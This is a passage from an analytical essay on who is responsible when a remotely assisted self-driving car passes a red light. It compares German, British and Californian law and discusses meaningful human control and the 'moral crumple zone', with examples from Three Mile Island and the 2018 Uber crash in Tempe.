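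California has also replaced its disengagement reports. Companies must now report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs somebody to fetch or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. Cases where an agent gets the car moving with advice alone don't count. The reports will therefore show how often advice fails to free a car, but not how often cars depend on advice.

The difference between the two jobs is less clear than it appears in the table. California defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task" in real time. Its definition of that task includes recognising and classifying objects, as the agent did with the traffic light, so a literal reading would make the agent a remote driver. But the rules also define a remote assistant as someone who gives a car information or advice when it can't manage a situation, and that describes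 the agent just as well.

The department probably had steering, braking and accelerating in mind, since it lists these as examples of remote driving. Even so, the overlap gives some support to Koopman's view that deciding whether a light is red is part of driving, whatever the person's job title. It also leaves open whether an agent is driving when they use Waymo's 2 mph tool to prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder.

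Definitions also differ over where a remote driver can be. As Shi and colleagues note, SAE International allows a remote driver to be inside the vehicle, as long as they aren't in the driver's seat or using its built-in controls. California's wording doesn't rule this out either. An employee steering with a joystick from the back seat could therefore be a remote driver in California, but not in Germany, where the person must be outside the car.

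### The same mistake in three places

The table applies each law to the car that passed the red light after a wrong answer. The British column assumes that the full scheme is running.

| | Germany | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the red light | Probably no ordinary traffic fine | The government can penalise the authorised company or the operator | Police can issue a notice to the company, with no set fine |
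| Payment for the injury | Keeper's insurer pays without proof of fault | Car's insurer pays without proof of fault | Cyclist must prove negligence or a defect |
| Position of the agent | Liable if proved negligent; could face a criminal charge | Probably not the driver | Receives no notice, but the cyclist could sue |
| Main uncertainty | Whether an answer counts as approving a manoeuvre | How to divide blame between the two companies | What follows from a notice |

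None of the three jurisdictions has a simple equivalent of a traffic ticket. This may be sensible, because a €200 fine wouldn't change the behaviour of a company with thousands of cars, while a limit on its fleet might. But a regulator will hesitate to restrict a whole service over one red light. A modest fine for each violation would give it an option between doing nothing and suspending a permit. A company with 500 violations a year would pay 500 fines, without anyone having to decide that its cars were unsafe.

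If the agent steered the car remotely, the result would change in all three places. In Germany, the remote driver could get the fine personally. In Britain, the car would no longer be driving itself, so ordinary driving law would probably apply. California's notice covers only cars in autonomous mode, so the police would have to pursue the remote driver, who might be in another state or country.

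A company can influence which rules apply by how it designs the agent's controls. Responsibility stays mainly with the company if the agent draws a path and the ADS follows it, but much of it moves to the agent if they steer along the same path themselves. This distinction is reasonable because someone who steers normally has more control than someone who gives advice. But an agent whose advice the car almost always follows may have nearly as much influence as one who steers, and a remote driver with a half-second delay may have less control than the legal distinction implies.

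### Meaningful human control

A court can decide who pays for harm caused by a self-driving car without deciding whether anyone really controlled the car at the time. Philosophers discuss the question of control under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase that became common in debates about autonomous weapons. Campaigners in those debates argued that a person who presses a button whenever a machine prompts them doesn't control what the machine does.

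Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from a single person to a whole system, including its software, designers and operators.

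The first condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If an oncoming cyclist is a reason to wait, the system should wait when there may be a cyclist and go when there can't be one. The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and its possible effects on the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

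A company could test tracking by showing its agents 200 recorded scenes with a portable traffic light that applies to the car's lane in half of them. Suppose that in clear daylight the agents say the light applies in 97 of the 100 scenes where it does and in only 4 of the 100 where it doesn't, so their answers follow the facts closely. When low sun shines into the camera, they say the light applies in 62 scenes where it does and 55 where it doesn't. Their answers then depend little on whether the light applies, so the system fails the tracking condition in those scenes, even though a trained person answers every question.

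A shortage of time can have the same effect. If agents are right 98 per cent of the time when they take 20 seconds but only 88 per cent when they take eight, an eight-second target leads to six times as many wrong answers. The manager who sets the target may therefore have more control than any agent over how often the cars pass red lights.

On this account, a car can be under meaningful human control without a remote agent. Software that always waits at a red light it can't interpret may respond better to the cyclist's safety than a hurried person does, but it would respond worse to the people stuck behind the car, who also have a reasonable claim to get past. A remote agent adds control only when their judgement makes the car more responsive to such reasons.

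Tracing is difficult in the traffic light case because the relevant knowledge may have been divided among several people. The agent understood that passing a red light is dangerous, but may not have known whether the car would set off at once, look for oncoming traffic first, or give the answer little weight. The engineers knew how the software weighed answers, but perhaps not how often agents were wrong in low sun. The operations manager may have known the error rate, but not what the software did with the errors. If no one could have put these facts together, no individual meets the condition, even though the company as a whole had the knowledge.

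Regulators can require somebody to answer for the whole system. In California, the person who completes a plan or report for a commercial permit must sign it under penalty of perjury. This gives them a strong reason to ask questions before signing, though it doesn't prove that they understood the system. Britain's Act makes it a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or withhold it, and senior managers can be guilty too.

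Responsibility is also harder to assign because the car can reject advice. Smith speculated after the San Francisco blackout that the cars might have rejected everything their remote agents could recommend, and called this the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the computer that refuses an astronaut's order in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An agent whose correct advice is rejected has no control over the outcome, but other people may still have some. If engineers deliberately made the car reject paths near pedestrians, a rejection carries out their decision. If the car rejects advice for a reason that nobody expected or can explain, the result is much harder to trace to anyone.

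### How much the two conditions ask

Critics can object that the tracing condition is too easy to satisfy. Every car has designers, so a company can always name an engineer and claim that a person was in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the person was in a position to understand the system's effects, so an engineer with no access to the agents' error rates wouldn't qualify. But they don't specify how much understanding is enough, and a company judging its own staff has an incentive to be lenient.

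The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count. A passenger wants to arrive, the company wants short waits, and the cyclist wants the car to stay where it is. In a later paper on cars that switch between a driver and software, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) arranged reasons on a scale, from a driver's immediate intentions to more general plans and values. The scale helps describe which reasons a car follows, but people still have to choose which it should follow. Traffic law largely settles this for red lights, but gives less guidance when a car can let an ambulance past only by driving onto a pavement.

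Companies with lower error rates usually deserve less blame, but two companies with the same error rate can deserve different amounts. Suppose the remote agents at each company give one wrong answer in 1,000. At the first company, the mistakes are isolated slips. At the second, nearly all of them happen in low sun, and a manager who knows this has decided that better cameras cost too much. The roads may be equally dangerous in both cases, but the manager knowingly accepted the risk on behalf of people who had no say, and deserves blame in a way that nobody at the first company may.

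### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

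One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators believed it had closed. Many early accounts blamed human error, and the operators did make mistakes, but the control room had given them misleading information.

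The remote agent is in a similar position. The car's software determines when the agent gets a question, what it says and which pictures come with it. The agent joins late, has seconds to reply and can't see anything outside those pictures. Yet an investigator who reads the log afterwards will see the agent's wrong answer more easily than the things that made it likely, such as the wording of the question or a target for fast replies.

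The law protects agents from some of this. In Germany, the keeper's insurance covers the technical supervisor, and labour law generally spares employees from paying for slight negligence at work. California's notice goes to the company. The cyclist would probably sue the company as well, because it has more money. A company may argue that its agents can't be a crumple zone because it pays for their mistakes.

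But blaming the agent can do harm even when the agent doesn't have to pay damages. The agent may lose their job or, in Germany, face a criminal trial. Blame can also end an investigation too soon. After the school bus mistake in Austin, for example, retraining the agent would not have fixed a question that combined two questions in one.

Criminal blame for a self-driving car crash can fall on one person, as it did after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company, but they charged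 Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The case also supports the strongest objection to Elish's idea, that the person nearest the machine may really be at fault. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and investigators found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. If the system were blamed for every operator's mistake, operators would have less reason to be careful. A remote agent who answers without looking at the picture also deserves some blame.

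A company could test whether an agent was careless or the job was badly designed by showing the original question and video to 50 other trained agents, mixed in with ordinary requests and with the same eight-second limit. If only one or two got it wrong, carelessness would be a reasonable suspicion. If 20 did, punishing one agent would be unfair and would leave the danger in place. The company could then repeat the test with a longer time limit or a clearer question to find out what caused the mistakes.

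Elish warns against blaming people who have little control, while Koopman warns that companies use the title "remote assistant" to make a driver's responsibility disappear. A duty of care that applied only to agents could make both problems worse, because the company could blame an employee who had breached it. The two concerns are compatible if the company owes the cyclist the same care as a human driver would, and has to pay for a wrong answer without a dispute over whether the agent, the software or the link was at fault. The agent would then be personally responsible only for real carelessness, such as replying without looking.
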